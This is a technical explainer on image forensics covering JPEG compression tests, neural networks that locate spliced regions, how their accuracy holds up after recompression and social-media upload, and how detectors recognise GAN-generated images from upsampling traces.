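Even the site's own demonstration claims more than the evidence clearly supports. FotoForensics concludes that somebody whitened the background of a dancer's portrait, brightened parts of the headdress and touched up the eyelashes. It bases this on the brightness of different parts of the image, without comparing the portrait with an unedited original. The metadata show that someone saved the file in Photoshop, but the site itself warns about Photoshop's automatic sharpening, which could explain at least some of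 the bright edges without any deliberate retouching.

### The dual JPEG compatibility test

In the example with steps of 5 and 3, a stored 4 is impossible in a twice-saved block, apart from the effect of pixel rounding. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) applies this reasoning to whole blocks and accounts for the rounding.

Their test starts from a known sequence of JPEG operations. A block is compatible with that sequence if at least one input, called an antecedent, would produce exactly that block, and incompatible otherwise. For example, a JPEG decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible 8 by 8 pixel blocks, so an edit made after decoding will almost always create an incompatible block.

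The program can't try every input, because even if each of the 64 values in a grey block could only be right or off by one, there would be 3⁶⁴ candidates. Instead, it reverses the operations approximately, then changes one value at a time by 1, starting from whichever candidate comes closest to the observed block. Decoding rounds each of the 64 pixels by at most ½, so the true antecedent lies within √(64 × ¼) = 4 of the starting point. If the program has tried every candidate within that distance and none fits, the block is incompatible, and somebody must have altered it.

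An untouched block always has an antecedent, the one it came from, so the test can come close to proof and in principle has no false positives. This guarantee requires the examiner to know the exact software and settings. The bound also assumes a mathematically exact DCT, which real encoders only approximate, and it fails for blocks with pixels clipped at 0 or 255.

A third possible outcome is an "unsolved" block, which means the program reached its limit of 5,000 steps before finding an antecedent or running out of candidates. Levecque and colleagues counted unsolved blocks as altered in their accuracy tests.

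They tested the method on 20 photographs, each saved at QF 60, 75 and 90 and then altered by an automatic inpainting program, which fills in a region with new content. When the altered pictures were not saved again, the compatibility test's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered blocks and on authentic ones) was 99.98 per cent, with no false positives. Three neural networks, including CAT-Net, which learns compression traces from examples, reached 67 to 76 per cent. The comparison favoured the compatibility test, because only it had the exact JPEG settings and the networks had learned mainly from splices and copy-moves. When the team saved the altered pictures again, the compatibility test's balanced accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

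| First save | Final QF 50 | Final QF 60 | Final QF 75 | Final QF 90 | Final QF 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF 60 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| QF 75 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| QF 90 | 50.4 | 50.6 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 99.0 |

The test works extremely well when the final save is higher quality than the first, and otherwise does little better than guessing, which would score 50. False positives stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in the successful cases and reached 1.4 per cent for QF 90 followed by QF 50. After two saves, however, the test provides statistical evidence of an edit rather than proof. The bound is much looser than for one save, so the program could hardly ever exhaust the candidates, and nearly all the blocks it marked were unsolved. A failed search is still good evidence of an edit if searches on authentic blocks almost always succeed, as they did here.

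A serious limit of the method is that the examiner must know exactly which software made the file. When the team searched with a different version of the DCT from the one used to make the file, most blocks came out as incompatible or unsolved, even at the correct quality factor. An examiner with the wrong software could therefore flag a genuine photograph as tampered. Trying many versions might solve this, since only the right one should make most of a picture compatible. Levecque and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Their study leaves out files that store colour at reduced resolution, the usual default for JPEG, and analysing a large picture can take hours.

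### After a coarser save or a resize

Double quantisation leaves weaker traces when the final save is coarser than the first. If the first step is 3 and the second is 5, no bins are empty, but successive bins receive one, two, two, one, two and two of the earlier values, and a program can sometimes detect that unevenness. If the steps are 2 and 6, as they are for the lowest nonzero horizontal frequency in an image saved at QF 90 and then QF 75, each bin receives three values and no pattern remains. Two saves with the same step also leave no pattern.

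Bianchi and Piva used AUC to measure the effect on pictures in which half the area had been saved earlier at QF 70.

| Earlier save | Final QF 50 | Final QF 60 | Final QF 70 | Final QF 80 | Final QF 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same grid | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| On a shifted grid | 0.493 | 0.497 | 0.557 | 0.920 | 0.993 |

Traces of an earlier save are more easily lost when its JPEG grid is shifted relative to the final one, because a coarse final save scatters the old coefficients too widely for them to cluster around their former multiples. If the first save was high quality, the traces nearly disappear even when the grids align. After a first save at QF 90, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.62 for every final quality tested from 50 to 80.

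A coarser save removes a ghost by rounding the pasted region's coefficients to multiples of a larger step. In the earlier example, the step at QF 50 is 11, so a coefficient of 18 becomes 22, and resaving at QF 75 now changes it. The compatibility test fails because a coarse save maps many inputs to the same output, so even an altered block has a possible antecedent.

Error level analysis can fail even if the image was never resaved at a lower quality. Repeated saves eventually turn the whole difference image black. According to the JPEG quality page of FotoForensics' *Tutorial*, a test at 75 per cent will probably show nothing if the last save was also at 75 per cent.

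Resizing the whole picture does more damage, because it mixes neighbouring pixels and changes the spacing of the old grid. If a platform shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width and height, each new 8 by 8 block covers the area of 16 old ones, and no choice of offset brings back the old coefficients. Bianchi and Piva state that resizing between the two saves makes their method and earlier ones like it fail. It also breaks the exact chain of operations that the compatibility test needs, and it raises the error level everywhere. If the forger resizes only the pasted figure, the figure loses its old compression pattern while the background keeps its own, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

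Cropping does less harm than resizing because it moves the grid without changing its spacing. Cropping defeats Lin and colleagues' method, but a program that searches all the offsets may still find the earlier save. These tests work best when an examiner has the forger's own file. Bianchi and Piva give the example of a court case in which one side submits pictures as the direct output of a particular camera. A forger would then have to keep the camera's format, so could not shrink the picture to hide the evidence.

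## How do neural networks locate a spliced region, and how well do they do after sharing?

Each test in the previous section looks for a compression trace defined in advance. A neural network can instead learn from examples what sets a pasted region apart, and it can combine several kinds of trace. The networks below are locators, which score every pixel and mark those above a threshold as altered. The marked area is called a mask.

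### Comparing patches with one another

Forged images are scarce, and no collection covers everything a forger might do. In *Fighting Fake News*, Huh, Liu and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a network only on real photographs, which are plentiful. The network learned to judge whether two patches could have come from the same camera at the same settings. The patches didn't need to be labeled by hand because cameras record their model, focal length, exposure and other details in the photo's EXIF metadata.

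The program cut patches of 128 by 128 pixels from 400,000 Flickr photographs. For each pair of patches, two copies of one network each turned one patch into a list of 4,096 numbers. Further layers used both lists to estimate, for each of 80 metadata fields, the probability that the patches had the same value. The program also resaved, blurred or resized patches, and the network learned to tell whether both had received the same treatment. This brought the total to 83 probabilities per pair. A small second network combined them into a single probability that both patches came from the same photograph.

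The program examines a new picture by laying a grid of patches over it, with 25 along the longer side. A 4:3 picture has 450 patches and about 101,000 pairs of patches. The program makes a map for each patch showing how consistent it is with every other patch. In a spliced picture, background patches are mostly consistent with each other and inconsistent with the pasted object. The program finds the pattern that most maps share, uses it to divide the picture in two, and treats the smaller part as the splice.

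A simpler version learned only whether two patches came from the same photograph. It located splices less well on the DSO-1 group photographs, with a pixel-level AP of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the full version. Colour alone is often enough to tell two photographs apart, so the simpler version could often succeed in training without learning subtler traces.

The full method ranked spliced pictures above authentic ones with an AP of 0.98 on the Columbia dataset and 0.87 on DSO-1, but only 0.55 on the 220 realistic forgeries that Korus also used. Some of those forged regions were small enough for the grid to miss. Others were copy-moves, whose pixels come from the same camera as their surroundings. The method also tended to mark overexposed skies as spliced, because a uniformly white area contains no camera traces to compare.

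### Learning the camera's noise

Noiseprint, an earlier network, turns a photograph into an image of the same size in which the scene has mostly disappeared and traces of the camera's internal processing stand out. These traces form a pattern that a pasted region interrupts. Because the pattern is fragile, *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) introduced Noiseprint++, a more robust version that also responds to what happened to the picture after it left the camera.

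They trained it on patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 24,757 untouched photographs by 1,475 camera models. The program put the photographs through 512 different sequences of resizing, compression and other changes. Two patches counted as a match only if they had the same camera model, position in the frame and editing history. The training loss for patch i is

loss = −log ( Σ e^(−s(i, j)) over matching patches j / Σ e^(−s(i, j)) over all other patches j )

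where s(i, j) is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two patches. Suppose there are one matching patch and two non-matching ones, all at a squared distance of 1. The fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. If the squared distance to the non-matching patches grows to 3, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss drops to 0.24. Training therefore pulls matching patches together and pushes the rest apart, without needing a single forgery.

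TruFor feeds both the Noiseprint++ output and the original picture into a transformer, a type of network in which every part of an image can draw on information from every other part. This stage does learn from forgeries whose altered regions are known. It produces an anomaly map that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

Authentic areas can look anomalous too, so TruFor also estimates how far to trust each value. In training, the target for this confidence map is

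t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g a

where g is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for an authentic one. An authentic patch of glare with an anomaly of 0.9 has a target of 0.1, meaning "do not trust this". For a new picture g is unknown, so the network has to predict t from the image. TruFor then weights the anomaly values by confidence when it computes one score for the whole picture. Suppose half of an authentic photograph has an anomaly of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.1, and the other half has the reverse. The plain average anomaly is 0.5, but the weighted average is only 0.18.

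### Learning compression traces

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. This works well for pixels but badly for DCT coefficients, whose meaning depends on their position. In an 8 by 8 block, a value of 5 represents average brightness in one corner and the finest variation in brightness in the opposite corner.

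CAT-Net, introduced in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021), solved this problem by recoding the coefficients as a stack of on-off layers, one for each coefficient value, and keeping the frequencies separate. The network can then learn how often each value occurs at each frequency in one part of the picture, and double quantisation leaves gaps in those counts. A second stream examines the pixels for noise and visible seams, and later layers combine the two streams.

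It is hard to locate a splice from a histogram of the whole picture because the histogram mixes coefficients from the authentic and pasted areas, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. Earlier networks that used such histograms could only classify the image as a whole. Kwon and colleagues first trained the compression stream on the easier task of distinguishing pictures compressed once from those compressed twice, and then trained the full network to mark forged pixels.

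### Combining fine traces with whole objects

Forgers usually add, remove or replace objects. In *Mesoscopic Insights*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) estimate that around 80 per cent of the forgeries in CASIA v2, a large collection of altered images, were made this way. Their locator, Mesorch, therefore looks for faint traces and recognisable objects at the same time. Later studies often use it as a benchmark.

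Mesorch uses the DCT to make a fine-detail and a coarse-detail version of the picture, and attaches the original picture to each. The fine version goes to a convolutional network, which is good at small local patterns, and the coarse version goes to a transformer, which is better at relating distant parts of a scene. Each network produces maps at four scales, from 1/4 to 1/32 of the picture's width and height. Decoders turn these eight maps into eight candidate masks, P₁ to P₈.

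Another network gives every pixel eight weights that add up to 1, and the final score for the pixel is

P = W₁P₁ + W₂P₂ + … + W₈P₈

The network can rely mainly on a fine-scale mask at the edge of a pasted figure and on a coarse-scale mask in its interior. A lighter version drops any scale whose average weight is low.

### Columbia, CASIA and COVERAGE

These locators are usually tested on a few old datasets. *When 2D Cues Fail* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists how many altered images each one contains and describes how the forgers made them.

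| Dataset | Altered images | Splices | Copy-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| CASIA v1 | 920 | 461 | 459 |
| CASIA v2 | 5,123 | 1,828 | 3,295 |
| COVERAGE | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Columbia contains only splices, but Huh and colleagues describe them as relatively simple, and nobody retouched them after pasting. Columbia University also has an older collection, the *Columbia Image Splicing Detection Evaluation Dataset*, which consists of the 128 by 128 blocks mentioned at the start. About a fifth of its "spliced" blocks are copy-moves, containing a strip copied from elsewhere in the same block. A high score on "Columbia" can therefore refer to either of two quite different tasks.

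CASIA v1 also consists mostly of plain cut-and-paste work. Half of it is copy-move, so scores on it don't measure splice localisation alone. CASIA v2 adds some reshaping and smoothing of edges. Researchers commonly train on v2 and test on v1, so the training and test images come from the same source.

COVERAGE contains only copy-move forgeries, which helps explain why locators score so low on it. Mesorch's F1 is 0.890 on Columbia and 0.840 on CASIA v1, but 0.586 on COVERAGE.

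### Why one locator has many scores

A locator's name refers to a design, and each research team that trains it gets different weights. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios*, compared the same designs after training on CASIA v2 alone and on a mixture of datasets. CAT-Net's F1 on Columbia was 0.584 with CASIA v2 alone and 0.915 with the mixture. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive Perception to Active Memory*, used another mixture and also varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training images. The F1 scores below are all for the CASIA v1 test set.

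| Study | Training | Mesorch | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mixture of datasets | 0.840 | 0.818 |
| Zhu and colleagues | CASIA v2 only | 0.740 | 0.721 |
| Guo and colleagues | Four datasets, 70 epochs | 0.703 | 0.603 |
| Guo and colleagues | Four datasets, 10 epochs | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Yu and colleagues | Three datasets, 50 epochs | 0.667 | 0.398 |
| Yu and colleagues | Three datasets, 20 epochs | 0.560 | 0.240 |

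TruFor's score ranges from 0.240 to 0.818, a wider gap than most of the compression tests below produce. If a paper retrains competing detectors only briefly, its comparison may mainly show that they needed more training.

Most of these programs resize every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, but some use 224 or 256 and one uses 1,024. Shrinking a large photograph to 512 pixels removes fine traces before the network processes it.

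The choice of threshold can also change a score considerably. Huh and colleagues' F1 of 0.88 on Columbia isn't directly comparable with Mesorch's 0.890, because they chose the best threshold for each picture after seeing the correct answer, which an examiner can't do. Yu (2026), in *OCBI*, reports that on COVERAGE a locator called Co-Transformers had an AUC of 0.887, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, but an F1 of only 0.285 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. It ranked altered pixels above authentic ones quite well but produced poor masks.

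### How much accuracy does recompression cost?

Because of these differences, the safest comparison is between the same trained network's scores before and after compression. The Mesorch, CAT-Net and TruFor figures below come from Zhu and colleagues' Mesorch study. The Co-Transformers and OCBI figures come from Yu, who trained both networks on CASIA v2 alone. Co-Transformers combines image content with noise traces, and OCBI is an extension of it.

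| Locator | Test set | No added compression | QF 90 | QF 70 | QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesorch | CASIA v1 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.771 | 0.655 |
| CAT-Net | CASIA v1 | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| TruFor | CASIA v1 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.685 | 0.494 |
| Co-Transformers | CASIA v1 | 0.741 | 0.704 | 0.613 | 0.489 |
| OCBI | CASIA v1 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.599 | 0.475 |
| Co-Transformers | Columbia | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.669 | 0.577 |
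| OCBI | Columbia | 0.861 | 0.840 | 0.745 | 0.671 |

Saving at QF 90 lowers the scores only slightly, while saving at QF 50 lowers them by between a fifth and two fifths. On CASIA v1, TruFor starts above CAT-Net but ends well below it, even though TruFor's noise pattern was designed to withstand processing. CAT-Net's smaller drop is also surprising, because a coarse save erases many of the compression traces the network is named after. It may rely heavily on its pixel stream.

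CAT-Net also held up well in the later study by Zhu and colleagues, which averaged results over six datasets. At QF 50 its F1 fell from 0.533 to 0.474, while Mesorch's fell from 0.593 to 0.465 and TruFor's from 0.531 to 0.318. The team's own model, RITA, scored highest, though its F1 fell from 0.643 to 0.539. RITA builds its mask in steps and uses each mask as an input to the next. But it scored below Mesorch on CASIA v1, 0.770 against 0.840, so its advantage lies in forgeries less like the training data.

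OCBI's effect on robustness depends on the dataset. The method uses two operations to combine information from neighbouring pixels, one guided by image content (A) and one by noise (N). The result depends on their order, and OCBI uses the difference between the two orders, AN − NA, as a correction. At QF 50, the correction raised F1 by 0.094 on Columbia but lowered it by 0.014 on CASIA v1 and by 0.048 on COVERAGE. With no added compression, the average gain over five datasets was 0.004. Yu trained each network with a single random seed, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

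Other processing can lower F1 as much as JPEG compression does. Halving the width and height of the images reduced the F1 of Co-Transformers to 0.627 on CASIA v1 and 0.682 on Columbia, close to the effect of compression at QF 70. Strong blurring with a filter 23 pixels wide reduced F1 on CASIA v1 to 0.294 for Mesorch and 0.130 for TruFor. Mesorch still scored 0.770 after the strongest random noise in the same test.

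### What happens after an upload?

Each platform compresses and resizes images in its own way, so Guo and colleagues uploaded altered pictures to four platforms in a November 2025 study. They do not name the dataset they used, but the scores before uploading match their CASIA v1 results for five of the six locators. Yu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, repeated the test in July 2026 with newly trained networks. Their pre-upload scores below are for CASIA v1, which is probably the dataset they uploaded.

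| Locator | Study | Before upload | Facebook | Weibo | WhatsApp | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesorch | Guo and colleagues | 0.703 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.677 | 0.583 |
| SparseViT | Guo and colleagues | 0.557 | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.506 | 0.365 |
| BoxPromptIML | Guo and colleagues | 0.552 | 0.532 | 0.536 | 0.530 | 0.477 |
| PIM | Guo and colleagues | 0.548 | 0.581 | 0.566 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
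| MFI-Net | Guo and colleagues | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.474 | 0.363 |
| WSCL | Guo and colleagues | 0.349 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.066 |
| Mesorch | Yu and colleagues | 0.560 | 0.499 | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.364 |
| PIM | Yu and colleagues | 0.505 | 0.438 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.308 |

Sharing on WeChat lowers every locator's score the most. Facebook, Weibo and WhatsApp reduce Mesorch's score by less than 10% in most cases. The losses may be larger for news photographs, because CASIA v1 pictures are only 384 by 256 pixels. Platforms have no reason to shrink pictures that small, but they may shrink a camera's full-size photograph several times over.

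The drop in F1 for WSCL, which is trained only on whole images labeled real or fake, is probably smaller than it looks. Guo and colleagues elsewhere give its CASIA v1 score as 0.140 and list 0.349 for a different method, WSCCL, so the starting figure seems to have come from the wrong row. If so, WSCL's F1 fell from 0.140 to 0.066 on WeChat, and the method already located spliced regions poorly before the upload.

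PIM, which looks for breaks in the relationships that a camera's processing creates between pixels, is an exception because its score rose on three platforms. Uploading an image can't add evidence of forgery, but it can raise F1 at a fixed threshold. Suppose a forged region has 100 pixels and a locator marks 200, of which 80 are correct. Its F1 is 0.53. If compression lowers all the scores, the locator might mark only 120 pixels, of which 72 are correct. It finds less of the forgery, but its F1 rises to 0.65 because the number of false marks falls from 120 to 48. Guo and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a similar effect could explain PIM's rise, though checking this would require separate precision and recall figures. In the 2026 test, PIM's score fell on all four platforms, so the improvement seems specific to one trained copy of PIM rather than to the method.

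BoxPromptIML, Guo and colleagues' own locator, lost little performance on three of the platforms despite learning from labels that were much quicker to draw. Volunteers needed up to 23 minutes to draw an exact mask around a forgery but about seven seconds to draw a rough box. A general-purpose segmentation network turned the boxes into approximate masks, which the locator then learned to reproduce.

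Unfamiliar forgeries reduce accuracy far more than any of these platforms. The copy of Mesorch that scored 0.703 on CASIA v1 scored 0.160 on DSO-1 and 0.299 on In-the-Wild, a set of 201 forgeries that Huh and colleagues collected from a satirical news site and a Reddit forum. More training does not necessarily help. Between 10 and 70 epochs, TruFor's average F1 on five unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.303 to 0.267, while its scores on familiar datasets rose. For a picture from the internet, accuracy may depend more on whether the forger used methods like those behind CASIA than on whether WhatsApp has compressed the image.

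### Does 3-D geometry help?

A pasted figure can match its surroundings in colour and texture but stand at an impossible depth. Light direction survives compression well, so geometry might too. Yu and colleagues tested this idea with GFrame, which combines the image's pixels with estimates of how far away each point is and which way each surface faces. A ready-made network makes these estimates from the single image.

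The estimates are often wrong, especially for a forged scene, so GFrame computes several measures of how reliable they are. The one for depth is

C = e^(−|∇²D|)

where D is the estimated depth and ∇²D measures how sharply its slope changes. On a flat floor ∇²D is 0 and C is 1. Where ∇²D is 2, C drops to 0.14. GFrame also checks whether the estimated surface directions agree with the depth. A learned gate uses these measures to decide how much geometry to add at each point.

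Geometry helped GFrame a little on images without further compression. Removing it lowered the average F1 from 0.592 to 0.553 on three familiar datasets and from 0.490 to 0.449 on five unfamiliar ones. Removing a training rule that gives extra weight to the edges of altered regions and rewards clear-cut scores had a larger effect, lowering the averages to 0.531 and 0.368. With depth but no surface directions, GFrame averaged 0.500 on the unfamiliar datasets, slightly better than the full system.

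The published averages overstate GFrame's lead over other locators on unfamiliar data. GFrame's average includes Columbia, where it scored 0.797, but the other locators' averages do not. Without Columbia, GFrame averages 0.414 and the next best locator about 0.308, which reduces GFrame's lead from 0.187 to 0.106.

The evidence that geometry helps after sharing is weaker. GFrame had the best scores on all four platforms, from 0.459 on WeChat to 0.581 on WhatsApp. But on CASIA v1 its F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.537 after compression at QF 100, which barely changes a picture, and to 0.225 at QF 50. IML-ViT, a 2023 transformer that doesn't use geometry, fell from 0.495 to 0.284 at QF 50, where it outscored GFrame. Yu and colleagues compared GFrame with and without geometry only on unprocessed pictures, so other parts of the design may contribute more to its platform results than geometry does. GFrame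 still relies mainly on pixels, and the fine traces in them are as vulnerable as those used by any other locator.

### How often do locators mark untouched photographs?

The usual F1 tests do not measure how well a program handles untouched photographs. An untouched photograph has no altered pixels, so F1 is zero if the program marks even one pixel and undefined if it marks none. Researchers therefore tend to leave them out. Every picture in Yu's OCBI test contained a forgery, as did every picture that Guo and colleagues uploaded.

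An older study, *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues, 2023), did test authentic images. It ran eight hand-designed methods and two neural networks on 3,925 ordinary web photographs and 2,778 untouched video frames. Most methods either marked large areas as fake or confidently picked out a prominent object as fake. The study's error score is roughly the average strength of this false marking, where 100 per cent would mean that every pixel had the highest possible score. The study did not count how many photographs received a false mark.

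| Method | Web photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|
| RGBN, a neural network | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| ManTra-Net, a neural network | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Error level analysis | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Best noise method on video frames | 5.4% | 0.4% |

Some of the web photographs had undergone innocent edits, such as removal of the background, so not every mark on them was a false alarm, but the video frames had no such edits. VidalMata and colleagues favoured the noise methods partly because these marked so little. The one in the table rarely marked authentic photographs because it rarely found anything, and its AUC was only 0.54 and 0.52 on two sets of altered pictures. ManTra-Net found forgeries better, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.68, but it marked about 95 per cent of the pixels in one of those sets as at least slightly suspicious. A stricter threshold cut that to 3.8 per cent.

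Both networks in that study predate TruFor, whose whole-image score is meant largely to prevent such false alarms. Guillaro and colleagues advise users to look at the anomaly map only if that score indicates a forgery, because the map of an authentic photograph shows only random irregularities. Where forgeries are rare, the score has to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose a picture desk receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are forged, and a program catches 80 of the forgeries but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the authentic photographs. The desk then has to check 1,070 flagged photographs, of which 990 are authentic.

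## How do detectors recognise an image made by a GAN?

Detectors of GAN images look for marks that generation leaves across the whole picture, because comparing one part with another, as a splice locator does, doesn't help when a generator made every pixel. The best understood of these marks arises because the generator repeatedly enlarges a small grid of values. Each time the grid doubles in width and height, the generator has to fill in three of every four values.

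### The upsampling trace

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) showed in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that the two usual methods of upsampling, or enlargement, amount to the same two steps. The generator inserts zeros between the existing values, then applies a filter that fills the gaps from neighbouring values. In transposed convolution, the generator learns this filter during training, while nearest-neighbour upsampling uses a fixed filter that copies each value into the gap beside it.

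A patch of plain wall might contain a row of equal values, 4, 4, 4. Inserting zeros between them gives 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. The filter (1, 1, 1) then replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours, so the flat row becomes an alternating one, 4, 8, 4, 8, 4. In two dimensions, the same filter turns a flat area into a fine grid, with rows of 4, 8, 4, 8 between rows of 8, 16, 8, 16. The grid in a real GAN image is usually much fainter.

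A spectrum makes a faint grid easier to find, because it gathers a pattern that repeats across the picture into a few points. It gives the strength of every spatial frequency in the whole image, much as the DCT does for one 8 by 8 block. For a row x of N values, the discrete Fourier transform at frequency k is

X(k) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

After the zeros go in, the row has 2N places and the old value x(n) sits at place 2n. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new transform is

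X′(k) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

For k from 0 to N − 1, X′(k) is the old spectrum, X(k). Adding N to k multiplies each term by e^(−2πin), which is 1, so X′(k + N) = X(k). Inserting zeros therefore copies the whole spectrum into the high frequencies.

The row of fours becomes 4, 0, 4, 0, which is an average of 2 plus an alternation of 2 up and 2 down. The alternation is the copy of the average. The filter (1, 1, 1) multiplies the average by 3 and the alternation by −1, so the row's values become 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 + 2 = 8. The filter (½, 1, ½) works better because it multiplies the average by 2 and the alternation by 0, which restores the row of fours.

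A filter that cleans up a flat wall may still leave copies of other patterns. For example, if a row of pixels repeats the values 120, 100, 80, 100, nearest-neighbour upsampling turns them into 120, 120, 100, 100, 80, 80, 100, 100. These steps contain an unwanted finer ripple, 41 per cent as strong as the original one. A stronger filter would suppress it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that too much filtering blurs the picture, which is also a sign that it is fake.

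The average is usually the strongest component of an image, so its copies stand out as bright peaks in the spectrum. Each later upsampling step doubles the period of the pattern, from two pixels to four, then eight. On a spectrum drawn with the lowest frequency in the centre, a four-pixel period lies at a quarter and three quarters of the width and height. Zhang and colleagues found bright blobs in those places in the spectrum of a face image from a generator with two upsampling steps.

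Upsampling may not be the only cause. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, found no consensus in the literature. Some researchers blame the convolution layers themselves, and others think the discriminator gives the generator too weak a signal about fine detail. Apart from any peaks, GANs also get the general balance of frequencies wrong. Durall and colleagues proposed penalising this error during training in 2020, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history.

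### Classifiers that use the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on spectra instead of pixels. They applied the Fourier transform to the red, green and blue channels, kept only the strength of each frequency, and took logarithms so that a few very large values didn't dominate the rest. Their fakes came from CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, such as a zebra into a horse. After training on real and fake horses alone, the classifier averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy over 14 categories of CycleGAN image, compared with 81.2 per cent for the same network trained on pixels.

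A detector can be trained without any fakes from the GAN it is meant to detect. The AutoGAN simulator passes a real photograph through a generator similar in design to that GAN's, which tries to reproduce the photograph. The output looks like the original but carries upsampling traces. A spectrum classifier trained on real horse photographs and these reconstructions averaged 94.0 per cent on the CycleGAN categories.

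The classifier trained on CycleGAN fakes scored 100 per cent on StarGAN, whose generator also upsamples with two transposed convolutions. It scored 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing, on GauGAN, which uses five nearest-neighbour steps. To test whether upsampling was responsible, Zhang and colleagues built CycleGANs with different upsampling methods. A classifier trained on images made with transposed convolution scored 93.1 per cent on such images and 54.0 per cent on nearest-neighbour ones. A classifier trained on both kinds scored 93.4 and 96.5 per cent. So the classifiers had learned the marks of particular upsampling methods, and a single classifier could learn both.

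Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, used the DCT of the entire image. They chose ridge regression, a deliberately simple classifier that weights each frequency and adds up the results. They trained it on 10,000 real faces and 10,000 from StyleGAN, a GAN known for convincing portraits, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It classified new faces with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.78 per cent for the same method on raw pixels.

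To see whether smoother upsampling would hide the trace, Frank and colleagues trained three StyleGANs to generate 256 by 256 pixel images of bedrooms. The DCT classifier scored 98.24 per cent with nearest-neighbour copying, 85.96 per cent when the filter (1, 2, 1) smoothed the copies, and 84.20 per cent with the wider filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). A small neural network still classified all three sets perfectly, so smoothing made the trace harder to find with a linear method but did not remove it. Frank and colleagues also tried to train GANs to match the spectra of real images by adding a penalty or a second discriminator, but either the addition had no effect or training collapsed.

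All these tests used fakes from the generator that supplied the training images. Such classifiers do much worse on fakes from other generators. When Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Frank's method on one GAN and tested it on nine others, it averaged 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

### A standard network trained on one GAN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, let the network learn which traces to use. They retrained a ResNet-50, already trained to recognise objects, directly on the pixels of 224 by 224 crops. All the fakes came from ProGAN, an earlier GAN that needs a separate model for each subject. The training set had 18,000 real and 18,000 fake images of each of 20 subjects, or 720,000 images in total.

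The team then tested the network on GANs it had never seen. Its AP was 0.996 on StyleGAN, 0.982 on StarGAN and 0.935 on CycleGAN. It was lower on GauGAN, at 0.895, and on BigGAN, at 0.845, which generates a thousand kinds of object with a single model. StyleGAN2 came out after they wrote the first version of the paper, and the detector scored 0.991 on it without retraining.

Detection improved a good deal when the training images covered more subjects and when some were randomly blurred or JPEG-compressed. With two subjects instead of 20, AP on BigGAN fell from 0.882 to 0.664 (in a version with heavier blur and compression). Blur and compression helped even on unprocessed test images. For example, applying each to half the training images raised AP on GauGAN from 0.670 to 0.981. A plausible reason is that they weaken the finest traces, so the network has to learn others that ProGAN shares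 with more generators.

These AP figures overstate how well the detector works with a fixed threshold. Its accuracy on StyleGAN was 87.1 per cent with the threshold from training, but would have been 96.8 per cent with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

### Comparing neighbouring pixels

In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan and colleagues looked for signs of upsampling in small groups of pixels instead of in the whole spectrum. Their method, NPR (neighbouring pixel relationships), divides the image into 2-by-2 blocks and subtracts the first pixel in each block from all four. A block with the values 100, 103, 98 and 101 becomes 0, 3, −2 and 1. A small neural network receives only these differences.

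The differences are informative because the four pixels in a block often came from the same value. Suppose the generator copies 10, 20, 40 into 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40 and then smooths the row with the filter (¼, ½, ¼). The middle pair becomes 17.5 and 25. The difference between them, 7.5, is exactly a quarter of the difference between the outer values, 10 and 40, and the same relationship holds for any three starting values. In a photograph, the second pixel of a pair can contain detail that its surroundings do not determine. A real generator applies many more filters, which makes the relationship more complicated, but the dependence remains because the same filters run over every block.

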